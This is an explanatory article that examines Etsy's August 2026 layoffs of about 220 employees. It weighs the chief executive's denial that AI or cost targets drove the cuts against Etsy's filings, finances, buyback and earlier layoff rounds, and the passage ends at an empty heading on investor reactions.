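# Etsy's August 2026 layoffs and the claim that AI did not drive them

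## What did Etsy announce in August 2026?

Etsy is an American company that runs an online marketplace for handmade, vintage and other unusual goods. On 5 August 2026 it announced that it would cut about 220 jobs, or 12% of its workforce. Most of those affected worked in product and engineering, the teams that decide what Etsy's site and app should do, and design and program them. The chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told employees the same day that neither artificial intelligence (AI) nor a cost target was the reason for the decision.

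The denial stood out because, as HRD's trade-press report *Not AI-driven* pointed out, many other employers were giving those two reasons for their own layoffs. It was also hard to take on trust because the jobs involved writing software, and AI tools can now do some of the work. Any test of the denial has to start with the facts of the announcement, some of which Etsy published in detail and some of which it did not disclose.

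### How Etsy makes money

Etsy, founded in 2005 and based in Brooklyn, New York, runs an online marketplace where independent sellers list goods, buyers order and pay through the site, and sellers ship the orders. In the second quarter of 2026 the marketplace had 87 million active buyers and 5.7 million active sellers, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Etsy Cuts 12% of Workforce to Move Faster* (2026). The number of buyers was roughly flat compared with a year earlier. In late October, James (2026) reported in *Etsy CEO addresses friction of AI vs. human creativity* that active buyers had grown in the third quarter for the first time in two years.

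Discussions of Etsy's finances commonly use two measures, gross merchandise sales (GMS) and the take rate. GMS is the total value of goods sold through the marketplace. The take rate is the share of GMS that Etsy keeps as revenue by charging sellers fees and selling them advertising.

If a buyer pays $100 for a handmade lamp, the whole $100 counts towards GMS. Etsy's take rate in the second quarter was 25.9%, so at the average rate Etsy keeps $25.90 and the seller gets $74.10 before the cost of materials and labour. Few sellers will pay exactly that share, because the rate is an average. A seller who spends heavily on Etsy's advertising gives up more of each sale than one who buys none.

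The same calculation works for the whole company. GMS on the Etsy marketplace was $2.6 billion in the quarter, and 25.9% of that is about $673 million. Retail TouchPoints reports revenue of $668.3 million, and the difference comes from rounding in the GMS figure. About two-thirds of the revenue, $456.1 million, was what Etsy calls marketplace revenue, and the other $212.2 million came from services.

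Etsy can therefore raise its revenue by getting more goods sold or by keeping more of each sale, and lately it has done both. Its take rate, the share of each sale it keeps, rose by 1.3 percentage points in a year, although about 0.8 of a point came from Etsy's sale of Reverb, a marketplace for musical instruments, in June 2025. Both ways of raising revenue depend on the site and the app, which have to show buyers goods they want while making room for advertisements. Because Etsy has no factories, product and engineering is about as close to the core of its business as a department gets. A cut that falls mainly there affects that core more directly than a cut to head office would.

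### A new chief executive

Patel Goyal became Etsy's chief executive on 1 January 2026, seven months before she announced the cuts. Etsy had named her to the post in October 2025, alongside its third-quarter results. Digital Commerce 360, a publication on online retail, reported then that her predecessor, Josh Silverman, would step down at the end of the year after more than eight years in the job and stay on as executive chair through 2026.

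She had worked at Etsy since 2011, had served as its chief product officer, and had spent nearly three years running Depop, a second-hand fashion marketplace that Etsy then owned. She was president and chief growth officer just before her promotion. In Etsy's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), she told investors that Etsy appealed strongly to buyers and sellers but had not consistently turned that strength into a good experience for customers.

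New chief executives often reorganise in their first year, and this one had once been responsible for much of the work she was now reorganising. A change of leadership could produce a restructuring like Etsy's without AI. A company could equally use a change of leadership to act on what it expects AI to do, so the timing alone is weak evidence about whether AI drove the layoffs.

### From approval to announcement

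Etsy set the announcement date before its board's audit committee had approved any cuts. On 17 July Etsy (2026) told investors that it would publish its second-quarter results after the market closed on Wednesday 5 August and take analysts' questions at 8:30 the next morning, New York time. On 30 July it completed the sale of Depop to eBay. On 3 August the audit committee, using authority delegated by the full board, approved the restructuring plan under which the jobs would be cut, as well as a new share buyback programme.

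On 5 August, Etsy published its results in a letter to shareholders, the plan in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Patel Goyal's memo to staff. Retail Dive noted that Etsy made the memo public on the day she sent it. The analyst call followed on 6 August.

The filing was a Form 8-K, which companies whose shares trade in the United States use to report important events between their quarterly and annual reports. These events include acquisitions, the departure of a chief executive, and restructurings that will cost a significant sum. A company normally has four business days to file the form, which has numbered items for different kinds of event. Etsy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists the restructuring plan under the item for the costs of closing or shrinking activities, and includes the shareholder letter and the staff memo as attachments under other items.

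Patel Goyal's denial that AI drove the layoffs carries somewhat less legal weight than the head count and the cost estimate. Etsy's description of the plan counts as "filed", which exposes the company to a specific liability towards investors who rely on a misleading statement in it. In that description, Etsy gave the plan's aim as a simpler structure with better coordination and quicker decisions, and did not mention AI. The denial is in the staff memo, and Etsy stated that neither the memo nor the shareholder letter counted as filed for that purpose. Companies routinely treat staff memos this way, and the general rules against securities fraud still apply to them.

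The public has not seen the whole memo. Etsy wrote in the Form 8-K that it was sharing the memo "in part", and Steiner (2026), in *Etsy Announces Layoffs after $1.4 Billion Infusion in Cash*, described the version on the company's website as redacted. Companies have innocent reasons to remove passages from a memo like this, such as leaving out internal logistics, and nothing suggests that the missing parts concern AI.

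### The size and cost of the cuts

Etsy said it would cut about 220 employees, roughly 12% of its workforce, leaving about 1,600. It estimated the charges at about $35 million and expected both the cuts and the charges to be substantially complete by 30 September, the end of the third quarter. Etsy warned that the cost estimate was preliminary and that legal requirements could delay parts of the plan.

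The figures are consistent. Adding 220 to 1,600 gives a workforce of about 1,820 before the cuts, and 220 is 12.1% of that. Some coverage used less precise numbers (Steiner wrote of 200 employees), but the filing is more reliable.

Dividing the $35 million in charges by 220 jobs gives an average of about $159,000 per job. Etsy rounded both numbers, so the true average could be a few thousand dollars higher or lower. Etsy said the charges were largely cash and consisted of severance payments, employee benefits and related costs. The average also covers both long-serving senior staff and recent hires, in more than one country, so it shouldn't be read as a typical severance payment. For example, an engineer earning $200,000 a year would receive about $61,500 from the minimum Etsy offered, 16 weeks of pay, which is well under half the average charge.

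The rest of the package helps explain the difference. McLymore (2026) gave the main terms in the Reuters report *Etsy lays off 12% of workforce as part of restructuring plan*: at least 16 weeks of severance pay, more for longer service, and continued healthcare support for up to 12 months. HRD listed the others. Staff outside the United States could receive a cash stipend instead of healthcare support. Everyone leaving would be paid for unused holiday and get a cash payment in recognition of their 2026 bonus and of company shares that were soon to become theirs. Etsy also offered immigration support, which matters to people whose right to stay in a country depends on their job.

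Etsy had made a very similar cut in December 2023, when it eliminated 225 jobs under Silverman. Retail Dive reported the severance terms at the time, and Fortune (2023) reported the expected cost.

| | December 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | 225 | about 220 |
| Share of workforce | 11% | 12% |
| Staff remaining | about 1,770 | about 1,600 |
| Expected charges | $25 million to $30 million | about $35 million |
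| Charges per job | $111,000 to $133,000 | about $159,000 |
| Minimum severance | 16 weeks' pay | 16 weeks' pay |
| Extra for length of service | one week per full year | amount not published |

The 2026 round cost between 20% and 40% more per job than the 2023 round. The payment for bonuses and shares may be part of the reason, since Retail Dive's list of the 2023 terms includes nothing similar. Higher salaries or more senior departures would also raise the cost per job. Etsy has not published enough detail to determine how much each factor contributed.

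If the two head counts cover the same business, Etsy's staff fell by about a fifth, from nearly 2,000 before the first round of layoffs to about 1,600 after the second. Between the rounds, it added only about 50 people, net.

Etsy also cut more than a tenth of its staff in 2023. Silverman attributed those layoffs to a hard market and to GMS that had barely changed since 2021, and he said openly that the company could not continue as it was. That precedent makes it easier to believe that Etsy could do so again without AI as the cause. But weak sales, the most obvious alternative explanation, do not explain the August 2026 layoffs, because sales were growing then.

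### What Etsy did not disclose

The largest gap in what Etsy disclosed is who lost their jobs. Patel Goyal told staff that most of the cuts were in product and engineering, but neither she nor the company gave a number. "Most" could mean anything from just over 110 people to nearly all 220. Etsy also did not publish the size of the department before the cuts, so outsiders can't work out what share of it was laid off. For example, 150 people would be 25% of a department of 600 but 15% of a department of 1,000.

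Etsy did not break down the layoffs by role, seniority or country. It offered immigration support and a stipend for staff outside the United States, but these terms do not show how many people each one covered.

An outsider would most want to know how the cuts were split by role and seniority. Product and engineering includes managers, designers and product specialists as well as programmers. If the 220 were mostly managers and coordinators, that would fit well with the simpler structure and faster decisions described in the filing. If they were mostly programmers, and the remaining teams were expected to produce as much code as before, that would be much harder to reconcile with a flat denial that AI drove the cuts. Everything Etsy published in August is compatible with either case.

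## What reasons did the chief executive give?

Patel Goyal gave her reasons in the memo to staff and, more briefly, in the letter to shareholders. She wrote that Etsy needed a different structure, with fewer barriers between teams and fewer levels of management. She also made denials about AI and cost, both narrower than a headline like "Not AI-driven" suggests.

### The denial about AI

Patel Goyal wrote, "These decisions weren't driven by AI." HRD quoted the next lines, in which she wrote that Etsy's future depended on its employees' creativity, judgement and expertise, and that the opportunity was to combine people with new technology and "not replace one with the other". Morton reported in *Etsy Lays Off 220 Employees, Cutting 12% Of Workforce In Restructuring* that an Etsy spokesperson also denied that AI had driven the cuts.

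Only the first sentence is about the layoffs. The rest is about what Etsy hopes for from people and technology in general. A company could sincerely hope for that and still decide it needed fewer programmers, so the rest adds little evidence to support the denial.

Patel Goyal also acknowledged that "AI is changing how all of us work," according to Retail Dive, and she expected it to keep changing how Etsy builds products. As the tools evolved, she wrote, the skills Etsy needed and "the ways we work together" had to evolve too.

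That last phrase makes the denial harder to interpret, because the restructuring changed how people at Etsy work together. If an AI tool lets a designer build a working prototype without waiting for a programmer, a company could merge its design and programming teams and need one manager instead of two. The second manager would lose the job because of a reorganisation that AI made worthwhile. Chief executives could honestly disagree about whether that layoff was AI-driven.

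Leaders at other companies were also distinguishing AI that changes work from AI that replaces workers, and Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) used Etsy as an example of this careful wording.

### The denial about cost

Patel Goyal said that savings were "a consequence of these changes" but not their objective, and that Etsy had not begun the work with "a cost reduction target" or with the aim of shrinking. In the shareholder letter, she also called the layoffs "not a cost-cutting move".

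The first two claims depend on the difference between an aim and a side effect. A family that moves to be near a school may end up paying less rent, and can truthfully say that rent wasn't the reason. The test is whether they would still have moved if the rent had been the same. Outsiders have no direct way to know whether Etsy would have made the same cuts if they had saved no money.

The claim about a target is easier to check for someone with access to Etsy's internal papers, because a target is a number that would normally appear in a budget or a board presentation. The claim is also about how the work started, so Etsy could have begun with a new organisation chart and set a savings figure later. By 5 August it had already included the expected savings in its profit forecast for the year.

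Silverman drew the same distinction about an earlier round of layoffs, when he was new to the job. He said that savings would follow from the cuts but were not the objective (King, 2017, *Etsy Is Reorganizing Its Workforce, Which Includes More Layoffs*). That round removed 15% of the staff, partly to reduce middle and senior management, and brought the year's total to about 230 people, or 22%.

The 2017 case supports Patel Goyal's account a little, since Etsy removed managers and described the savings as secondary years before AI tools could write much code. It also makes her wording less informative, because if two chief executives explained their layoffs the same way nine years apart, that may just be how Etsy's chief executives tend to explain layoffs.

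### The case for a new structure

In the shareholder letter, Patel Goyal promised "fewer silos to reduce handoffs" and "flatter, faster teams" that would take on broader and more complex problems (quoted in Home News Now, *Etsy Q2 results show signs of resilience for online marketplace*, 2026).

A silo is a team that works largely apart from the others, with its own goals and task list. In a handoff, one team finishes its part of a job and passes the rest to another. To show buyers more reliable delivery dates, for example, Etsy might need one team to collect the information from sellers, another to display it in search results and a third to repeat it at checkout. Each team would have to fit the work around its own plans, so a change that took a few days to program could take months to reach buyers. A single team responsible for the whole problem avoids most of that waiting.

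A "flatter" company has fewer levels of management between the chief executive and the people doing the work, and each manager supervises more people. Decisions go through fewer people, but each employee usually gets less of a manager's time.

Patel Goyal also told shareholders that the new structure was meant to get customers to buy more often and keep coming back. Purchase frequency over the previous 12 months was indeed slightly lower than a year earlier, although the decline was slowing. The biggest contributor to GMS growth was a higher average order value, mostly because listing prices had risen. Whether a buyer returns depends on search, recommendations, delivery and much else, so separate teams tend to handle the problem badly. This specific aim makes the organisational explanation more credible than a general wish to be faster would.

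Merging teams and removing levels of management is less convincing as an explanation for the number of jobs cut. A company can do both without laying anyone off if it moves some managers back into design or programming. A rough calculation also shows that removing managers alone would probably not account for cuts on this scale.

Suppose a department has 800 people who design and program, with one manager for every five people at each level. It needs 160 managers for those 800, 32 more to manage the 160, and about seven above them, or roughly 200 in total. If each manager looks after eight people instead, the department needs about 114 managers. This greatly changes how the department works and removes about 85 jobs.

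Etsy cut more than 110 jobs in product and engineering, and possibly close to 220. The hypothetical 1,000-person department would have been more than half of the company. The result depends on the assumed team sizes, and going from five people per manager to ten would remove about 110 jobs. But some of the cuts probably fell on people who weren't managers. Merging teams can explain some of those cuts, because two teams that each had a product specialist may need only one between them after a merger. The rest would have to come from dropping work or expecting fewer people to do the same work.

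The reorganisation had also begun before August. In September 2025 Etsy's chief product officer, Nick Daniel, left and Etsy put one executive, Rafe Colburn, in charge of both product and engineering for the marketplace, according to Value Added Resource's *Etsy Announces Executive Changes, Depop DEI Updates*. Colburn reported to Patel Goyal. By February 2026 she was chief executive, and that month she described a reorganisation of product and engineering to analysts. The August layoffs therefore continued a change she had been overseeing for almost a year, so she is less likely to have come up with the structural explanation afterwards to justify them.

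This history doesn't rule AI out, though. Value Added Resource expected AI to be a major focus for Colburn in the new role. The two explanations are also compatible, and another chief executive gave both. In *CEO Ash Kulkarni's organizational announcement to Elastic employees*, Kulkarni told staff at Elastic, which makes search and data software, to expect "a simpler structure, with fewer layers, less complexity, and less friction". Patel Goyal could have written the same about Etsy, but Kulkarni also wrote that in some areas AI and automation were "letting us operate with leaner teams".

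### Why August

Patel Goyal expected staff to ask why Etsy was making cuts just as its results were improving, and she answered in a section of the memo called "Why now". Steiner quoted most of it. Patel Goyal wrote that the decisions reflected "where Etsy needs to go next" rather than the latest quarter or even the year, and that recent progress let Etsy act "from a position of strength". Etsy was also about to start planning for 2027, and she did not want teams to plan around "an organization we already knew needed to change".

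In another passage of the memo, which Morton quoted, she wrote that her first priority had been to get Etsy growing again and that it now had to reach "the next level of growth".

Etsy was in a stronger position than at its previous round of layoffs. In December 2023 it expected its gross merchandise sales (GMS) for the quarter to fall by 1% to 2%. In the second quarter of 2026 the marketplace's GMS rose by 7.5%, and Etsy had about 350,000 more active buyers than in the previous quarter. However, it still had 0.4% fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and it forecast that GMS growth would slow to between 4% and 6% in the third quarter. Etsy's stronger position explains why it could reorganise without a crisis forcing it to, but not why the reorganised company should be smaller.

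The point about planning is more specific and fits the timetable. Etsy expected to finish the cuts by the end of September, and companies whose financial year follows the calendar usually settle next year's budgets in the autumn. That is a reason to make the cuts in August rather than, say, November, but it doesn't explain what caused them. The words "already knew" suggest that Patel Goyal had reached her conclusion some time before the audit committee approved the plan on 3 August.

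### What Etsy filed and what it furnished

Etsy "filed" its description of the restructuring plan but only "furnished" the documents in which Patel Goyal made her denials. The difference affects what an investor would have to prove to sue.

Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents. An investor has to show that the statement was misleading about something important, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that it affected the price and caused their loss. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to mislead them, but the company can defend itself by proving that it acted in good faith and didn't know the statement was misleading.

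Section 18 does not cover furnished documents, but Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule, does. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 has to prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. So if AI had been the main reason for the layoffs and Patel Goyal had known it, furnishing the memo would not have protected the company from a claim over the denial. The investor would still struggle to win, because they would need to show that "weren't driven by AI" was false, which is hard when "driven" is such a loose word, and that the falsehood mattered to the share price.

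Etsy also said the memo would not automatically become part of its other filings. This matters most for the documents a company uses to sell new shares, because investors can sue the company over errors in them without proving intent.

None of this suggests that Etsy doubted what was in the memo. It also furnished the shareholder letter, which contained its revenue and profit, and it had published only part of its layoff memo in December 2023 too.

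The memo appears in the Form 8-K under an item named after Regulation FD, a rule against giving important information to some investors before others. In July Etsy had told investors that it uses its investor website and news blog to comply with that rule. Patel Goyal addressed the memo to employees, but she would have known that shareholders, journalists and Etsy's sellers would read it too.

In its filing, Etsy described the plan much more briefly and mentioned neither AI nor savings. The form requires a company to describe the circumstances that led to a restructuring, and leaving out the main cause would have carried some legal risk, so the omission is slight evidence for both denials. It is only slight because Etsy wrote that the plan would serve its "long-term strategic priorities", which could cover almost anything, including AI, and gave a simpler structure as only one way of serving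 them. Etsy also listed the plan's objectives among its forward-looking statements, which get some legal protection if events turn out differently.

### Four meanings of "AI-driven"

Whether the denial is true depends on what counts as an AI-driven layoff. AI can cause job cuts in at least four ways, and Patel Goyal's wording does not address them all equally.

| Sense | Meaning | Example | Does the memo deny it? |
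|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI already does the work of the people dismissed | A tool takes over the software testing that ten people used to do, and the ten lose their jobs | Yes |
| Anticipation | The employer expects AI to let fewer people do the work | A company expects its programmers to be much faster next year and cuts the team now | Partly |
| Reallocation | The employer cuts jobs to pay for AI or to make room for staff with AI skills | A company dismisses web designers and hires machine-learning specialists | Only in part, through the denial of a cost target |
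| Market pressure | AI changes what customers or competitors do, and the employer cuts jobs in response | Shoppers start asking chatbots for gift ideas, visits to a shop's site fall, and it cuts staff | Not specifically |

"Weren't driven by AI" could mean that none of the four senses applies, or only that AI wasn't the main cause, in which case any of the four could have contributed. Her other statements give some idea of which reading fits each sense.

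She came closest to ruling out the idea that AI had replaced workers. Besides denying generally that AI drove the layoffs, she wrote that the opportunity was not to replace people with technology. If AI tools had already taken over the work of many of the 220 people laid off, the memo would be misleading on any ordinary reading.

It is less clear whether Etsy cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects. An employer that expects AI to let fewer people do the work would usually want a smaller workforce, and Patel Goyal denied starting with that goal. But she also expected AI to keep changing how Etsy builds products, and she wanted the company to grow faster with 12% fewer staff. Unless Etsy planned to drop a lot of work, each remaining employee would have to get more done. Fewer handoffs or better AI tools could make that possible, and she did not distinguish between the two.

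The memo largely leaves open the possibility of reallocation, and some of the chief executive's other remarks suggest it. She wrote that the skills Etsy needed had to change, and that it would keep hiring in areas important to its long-term strategy. The trade publication CX Dive reported that she told analysts in August that the changes would involve "deepening our machine learning expertise". The finance chief also spoke about machine-learning skills. Machine learning is a form of AI, so dismissing some engineers to make room for machine-learning specialists would be reallocation in the ordinary sense.

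Her denial of a cost target counts against one version of reallocation, in which a company cuts jobs to free money for AI. The Next Web's *Etsy is cutting 12% of its staff* gave Visa as an example of this. But a company can change the mix of skills on its payroll without a savings target.

Only the memo's general denial bears on market pressure. AI was already affecting how people found things to buy on Etsy, which had been testing an app inside ChatGPT since May. Bank of America analysts quoted by Retail Dive considered that app unusually important to Etsy's prospects. They also thought Etsy's emphasis on craftsmanship and human connection would protect it where AI makes ordinary goods more interchangeable. On that view, Etsy had less reason than most retailers to cut jobs because of AI-driven competition, but a strong reason to get better at helping shoppers find things. Patel Goyal named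 making things easier to find as one of the restructuring's aims.

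## Was it a cost-cutting move?

Patel Goyal told shareholders that the layoffs were "not a cost-cutting move". Etsy's accounts show how much money the company had and roughly what the cuts would save, but not what she and the board wanted. A company might cut costs because it is short of money or because it wants more profit. The accounts come close to ruling out a shortage of money, but a wish for more profit is much harder to exclude.

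### A profitable business with a net loss

Etsy's second quarter, April to June 2026, ended before the layoffs. Revenue was $668.3 million, about $19 million more than analysts had forecast, according to AP's *Etsy* (2026). Gross merchandise sales on the marketplace rose 7.5%. Retail Insight Network (2026) reported that operating income, or profit before interest and tax, rose by a third to $125.2 million.

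Profit from continuing operations, the businesses Etsy still owns, rose much faster, from $45.6 million to $114.3 million. The increase overstates Etsy's improvement because a non-cash currency loss of $25.4 million had reduced profit a year earlier (Etsy, 2025). Operating income is a better guide to how the marketplace was doing.

Yet Etsy reported a net loss of about $46.7 million for the quarter because of Depop. After agreeing in February to sell Depop to eBay, Etsy began reporting it as a discontinued operation. It removed Depop's revenue and costs from the other lines of its accounts and reported the net result on a single line. In the second quarter, that result was a loss of $160.9 million. Subtracting $160.9 million from the $114.3 million profit gives the reported net loss, apart from rounding.

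That line includes Depop's trading losses and costs of the sale, such as advisers' fees, taxes and write-downs. Market Inference (2026) put the loss from discontinued operations at $35.0 million in the first quarter. If Depop lost money at the same rate in the second quarter, about $126 million of the loss came from something else. Some of that may be a write-down. Accounting rules limit the value of a business being sold to what the seller expects to receive after costs, so the seller has to record an expected loss before the sale closes but can't record a gain until it does.

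Etsy paid $1.6 billion for Depop in 2021 and agreed to sell it for about $1.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *EBay Buys Fashion Marketplace Depop, Reports Robust Results* (2026). That difference alone doesn't explain a loss on the sale, because a loss is measured against the value of the business in the seller's accounts at the time, not the original purchase price. In 2022 Etsy had already written off about $1 billion of what it paid for Depop and another marketplace, Elo7.

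Reports also disagreed about the loss per share, which was 36 cents according to AP and 49 cents according to The Next Web. Both figures fit the same total loss, divided by about 130 million shares for AP's figure and 95 million for The Next Web's. The larger share count probably includes shares that Etsy might have to issue in future.

None of this gave Etsy a reason to cut marketplace staff. The loss came from Depop, which Etsy had already arranged to sell, and laying off marketplace engineers would not have reduced it. Even with Depop's losses, Etsy made a net profit of $23.0 million in the first half of the year.

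### Why reports gave different growth rates

The August coverage gave three growth rates for the same $668.3 million of revenue. Barchart's *Etsy (NYSE:ETSY) Reports Strong Q2 CY2026* (2026) described revenue as flat, while other reports gave growth of 6.2% or 9.3%. All three are correct, but they use different starting points.

| What the 2025 figure includes | Revenue, second quarter of 2025 | Growth to 2026 |
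|---|---|---|
| Etsy, Depop and two months of Reverb | $672.7 million | −0.7% |
| Etsy and two months of Reverb | $629.1 million | 6.2% |
| Etsy marketplace only | about $611.5 million | 9.3% |

Etsy sold Reverb on 2 June 2025, so that year's second quarter includes about two months of Reverb. Etsy (2025) put Reverb's contribution to the quarter at $17.6 million. The continuing-operations figure for 2025 includes Reverb but not Depop, so the 6.2% rate compares the Etsy marketplace alone with the Etsy marketplace plus about two months of Reverb.

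The 9.3% rate is the most useful for judging the layoffs because they affected the staff of the Etsy marketplace. It is higher than the growth in GMS because Etsy also kept a larger share of each sale. Etsy had become a smaller company with a faster-growing business, so anyone relying on the "flat" figure would wrongly conclude that it had stopped growing and needed to save money.

### What the cuts could save

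In its August filing, Etsy estimated what the layoffs would cost but not what they would save. Assuming the 220 people cost Etsy an average of $200,000 to $300,000 a year each in salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes, eliminating their jobs would save roughly $44 million to $66 million a year. At that rate, the savings would cover the $35 million in charges in six to ten months. The savings would be larger if they included company shares given to staff, and smaller if Etsy made new hires.

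Savings on this scale would matter to Etsy's profit margin, adding between 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points if annual revenue is about $2.8 billion. That revenue figure is also an assumption, based on $1.29 billion in the first half and an expected busy Christmas season.

Morton reported that Etsy had already included some of the savings in its improved forecast for full-year adjusted EBITDA margin (profit before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and some other items, as a share of revenue). The new forecast was 29% to 30%, and MarketBeat (2026) gave the earlier one as 28% to 30%. Etsy therefore raised only the lower end, which lifted the midpoint by half a percentage point, or about $14 million.

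If the departing employees left the payroll at the end of August on average, Etsy would save $15 million to $22 million in the last four months of 2026. That alone would explain the improved forecast. Etsy also raised its sales forecast the same day. Higher sales would normally add some profit, so Etsy may have planned to spend part of the savings, or it may have been cautious.

The revised forecast is the most direct evidence that the cuts were good for profit, but it is weaker evidence of why Etsy made them. Once the audit committee had approved the plan, Etsy had to include the savings in any honest forecast, even if it had reorganised purely for speed.

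### The buyback, the Depop money and Elliott

The same committee that approved the layoffs on 3 August also authorised Etsy to buy back up to $2 billion of its own shares, according to Etsy's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 5 August. A buyback returns cash to the shareholders who sell and raises profit per share by spreading the same profit over fewer shares. Cutting staff can also raise profit per share, so critics had reason to see the two decisions as parts of one plan. The Next Web called talk of speed and focus "standard cover" for profitable technology companies that cut staff while spending freely on AI and buybacks.

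The savings were far too small to pay for the buyback, though. At $44 million to $66 million a year, they would take 30 to 45 years to reach $2 billion. The Depop sale, which closed six days before Etsy announced the layoffs, brought in much more cash. Etsy's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 30 July put the payment at about $1.4 billion, including $200 million of adjustments and interest on top of the $1.2 billion price. That is enough to cover 70% of the new buyback.

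Etsy was also buying back shares before the Depop money arrived. It spent $145 million in the first quarter and about $250 million in the second. The $2 billion is a limit on buybacks with no end date, and the board can change or cancel it at any time. Companies tend to make several financial decisions just before they publish results, so the shared date is not strong evidence that these decisions had the same purpose.

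The buyback shows that Etsy could afford to keep the 220 people. This is strong evidence that the company didn't lay them off for lack of money, but Etsy may still have wanted higher profits for its shareholders.

At least one Etsy shareholder, Elliott Investment Management, was likely to care about that. Elliott is an activist investor, a fund that buys a stake in a company and presses it to make changes that would raise the share price. Marc Steinberg, a partner at Elliott, joined Etsy's board in February 2024. Elliott still held Etsy shares at the end of 2025, according to a headline in finanzen.at's *Etsy Aktie*.

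Activists often ask companies to sell secondary businesses, buy back shares and cut costs. Since Steinberg joined the board, Etsy has sold Reverb and Depop, enlarged its buyback and cut 12% of its staff. Long-term shareholders had good reason to want changes. Even after the shares rose strongly in 2026, $1,000 invested in Etsy five years earlier was worth about $376 in late October, according to StockStory's *Why are Etsy (ETSY) shares soaring today* (2026).

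The pattern makes a profit motive more plausible, but it is circumstantial evidence. Etsy had cut 11% of its staff less than two months before Steinberg became a director, so it did not need an Elliott partner on its board to cut jobs. One director can't approve a layoff plan alone, and nothing Etsy published in August links Elliott to these layoffs.

### Growth and reinvestment

The best evidence for Patel Goyal's denial is that Etsy was under no financial pressure to cut anyone in August. Sales had grown for three quarters in a row, the marketplace was profitable, and MarketBeat reported that Etsy held $1.6 billion in cash even before the Depop payment.

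Etsy also planned to keep spending on areas including product, engineering, customer operations and machine-learning skills. A company that wanted only to reduce costs would have less reason to hire in the department it had just cut. If Etsy spent, for example, $20 million a year on new staff, the net savings estimated above would fall to between $24 million and $46 million.

However, Etsy did not say how much of the savings it would reinvest. Companies like Etsy always spend money on product and engineering, so almost any future budget would fit a plan to "continue investing". The margin forecast suggests that Etsy expected to keep some of the savings as profit, at least in 2026.

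### How the earlier cuts compare

Patel Goyal's distinction between savings and aims is weak evidence on its own about whether the 2026 layoffs were meant to cut costs, because Silverman drew the same distinction in 2017, when Etsy was under open pressure to spend less. That spring, the hedge fund black-and-white Capital had publicly criticised Etsy's spending, and the board had replaced the previous chief executive with Silverman. Etsy went on to cut about 22% of its staff that year.

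The December 2023 layoffs are a better comparison, because they were almost the same size and Etsy described them very differently. In the filed part of its *Form 8-K* (2023), Etsy listed "reduce operating costs" among the plan's aims and said it expected savings, particularly on pay and benefits. Silverman blamed flat sales and employee expenses, which had grown despite earlier cost-cutting and hiring pauses. He wanted a "sustainable cost structure".

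In 2026, by contrast, sales were growing and the number of staff had barely changed in more than two years, so Silverman's complaint that staff costs were rising without more sales would have made little sense. The two staff counts cover roughly the same business because Etsy specified in 2023 that its 1,770 remaining employees worked for the core marketplace, and by August 2026 it had sold both Reverb and Depop.

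In the new filing, Etsy kept the 2023 filing's idea of matching the organisation to its strategic priorities but left out every reference to costs. Because this was the filed description of the plan, the omission supports the denial more than anything in the staff memo could.

There are two reasons not to give it too much weight. First, investors generally welcome cost cuts from a company with flat sales but may worry if a growing company announces them, so Etsy had less to gain from mentioning costs in 2026. Second, the 2023 memo used the language of reorganisation for an openly cost-cutting plan. Silverman wanted a "leaner, more agile team" that could move fast, and stressed a simple structure with clear lines of responsibility. Patel Goyal's talk of flatter, faster teams is similar.

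Etsy's lack of financial distress doesn't rule out a wish to save money either. The company was also comfortably profitable in 2023, when it said it wanted lower costs. It expected an adjusted EBITDA margin of 27% to 28% for the last quarter of that year, only slightly below the 29.2% it achieved in the second quarter of 2026.

The evidence best fits the view that Etsy welcomed the savings and that they probably influenced how many jobs it cut, even if they weren't the original reason for the plan. The reorganisation had been under way for months, and a new structure can determine which jobs a company no longer needs. But how many of the people in those jobs it moves to other work depends partly on money. Etsy could have moved more of them and accepted a lower margin.

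### What happened in the third quarter

In the third quarter (July to September), the first to include the layoffs, Etsy beat its own forecasts for sales and margin.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $668.3 million | $692.5 million |
| Growth in revenue on a year earlier | 9.3% (marketplace) | 10.9% |
| Growth in marketplace GMS | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Take rate | 25.9% | 26.2% |
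| Adjusted EBITDA | $195 million | $210.4 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA margin | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| Operating margin | 18.7% | 16.1% |

In August, Etsy expected GMS to grow 4% to 6% in the quarter, with an adjusted EBITDA margin of 28% to 30%. Revenue growth is easier to interpret for this quarter than for the previous one because Etsy had sold Reverb before the third quarter of 2025 began.

The last two rows of the table move in opposite directions, probably because of the cost of the layoffs. Severance pay reduces operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, but Etsy excludes such one-off costs from adjusted EBITDA. Adjusted EBITDA was about $70 million higher than operating income in the second quarter and about $99 million higher in the third. If depreciation, stock-based pay and the other excluded items stayed about the same, the layoffs cost roughly $29 million in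 the third quarter. That is a little below the $35 million Etsy expected, but departing staff may also have given up shares, which would reduce stock-based pay and make this estimate too low.

The higher adjusted margin is weak evidence of how much the cuts saved. Etsy (2025) put the marketplace's margin a year earlier at "just shy of 30%", so it probably rose by about half a percentage point over the 12 months. One month without the 220 salaries would save between $3.7 million and $5.5 million, or 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points of margin in a quarter of this size. But revenue also grew by more than 10%, and many of Etsy's costs, such as rent and head-office staff, don't rise in step with sales. That growth could have produced the same improvement without any layoffs.

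Product development spending is a better measure of whether Etsy keeps its promise to reinvest. It includes much of the pay of product and engineering staff. If Etsy replaces many of the people it laid off with people who have different skills, this spending should dip and then recover during 2027. If Etsy keeps most of the savings, the spending should fall as a share of revenue and stay lower. The third quarter was too early to show which is happening, because Etsy still paid the departing staff normally for several weeks of it and had little time to hire anyone new.

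Even a clear answer would show only the effect of the cuts, which may not match what Etsy intended. Etsy could have planned to reinvest the savings and then found no one suitable to hire, or it could have wanted higher profits and later changed its mind. A quick recovery in spending would still make the denial more believable, since a company seeking savings would be unlikely to give them up within a year.

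### How investors reacted

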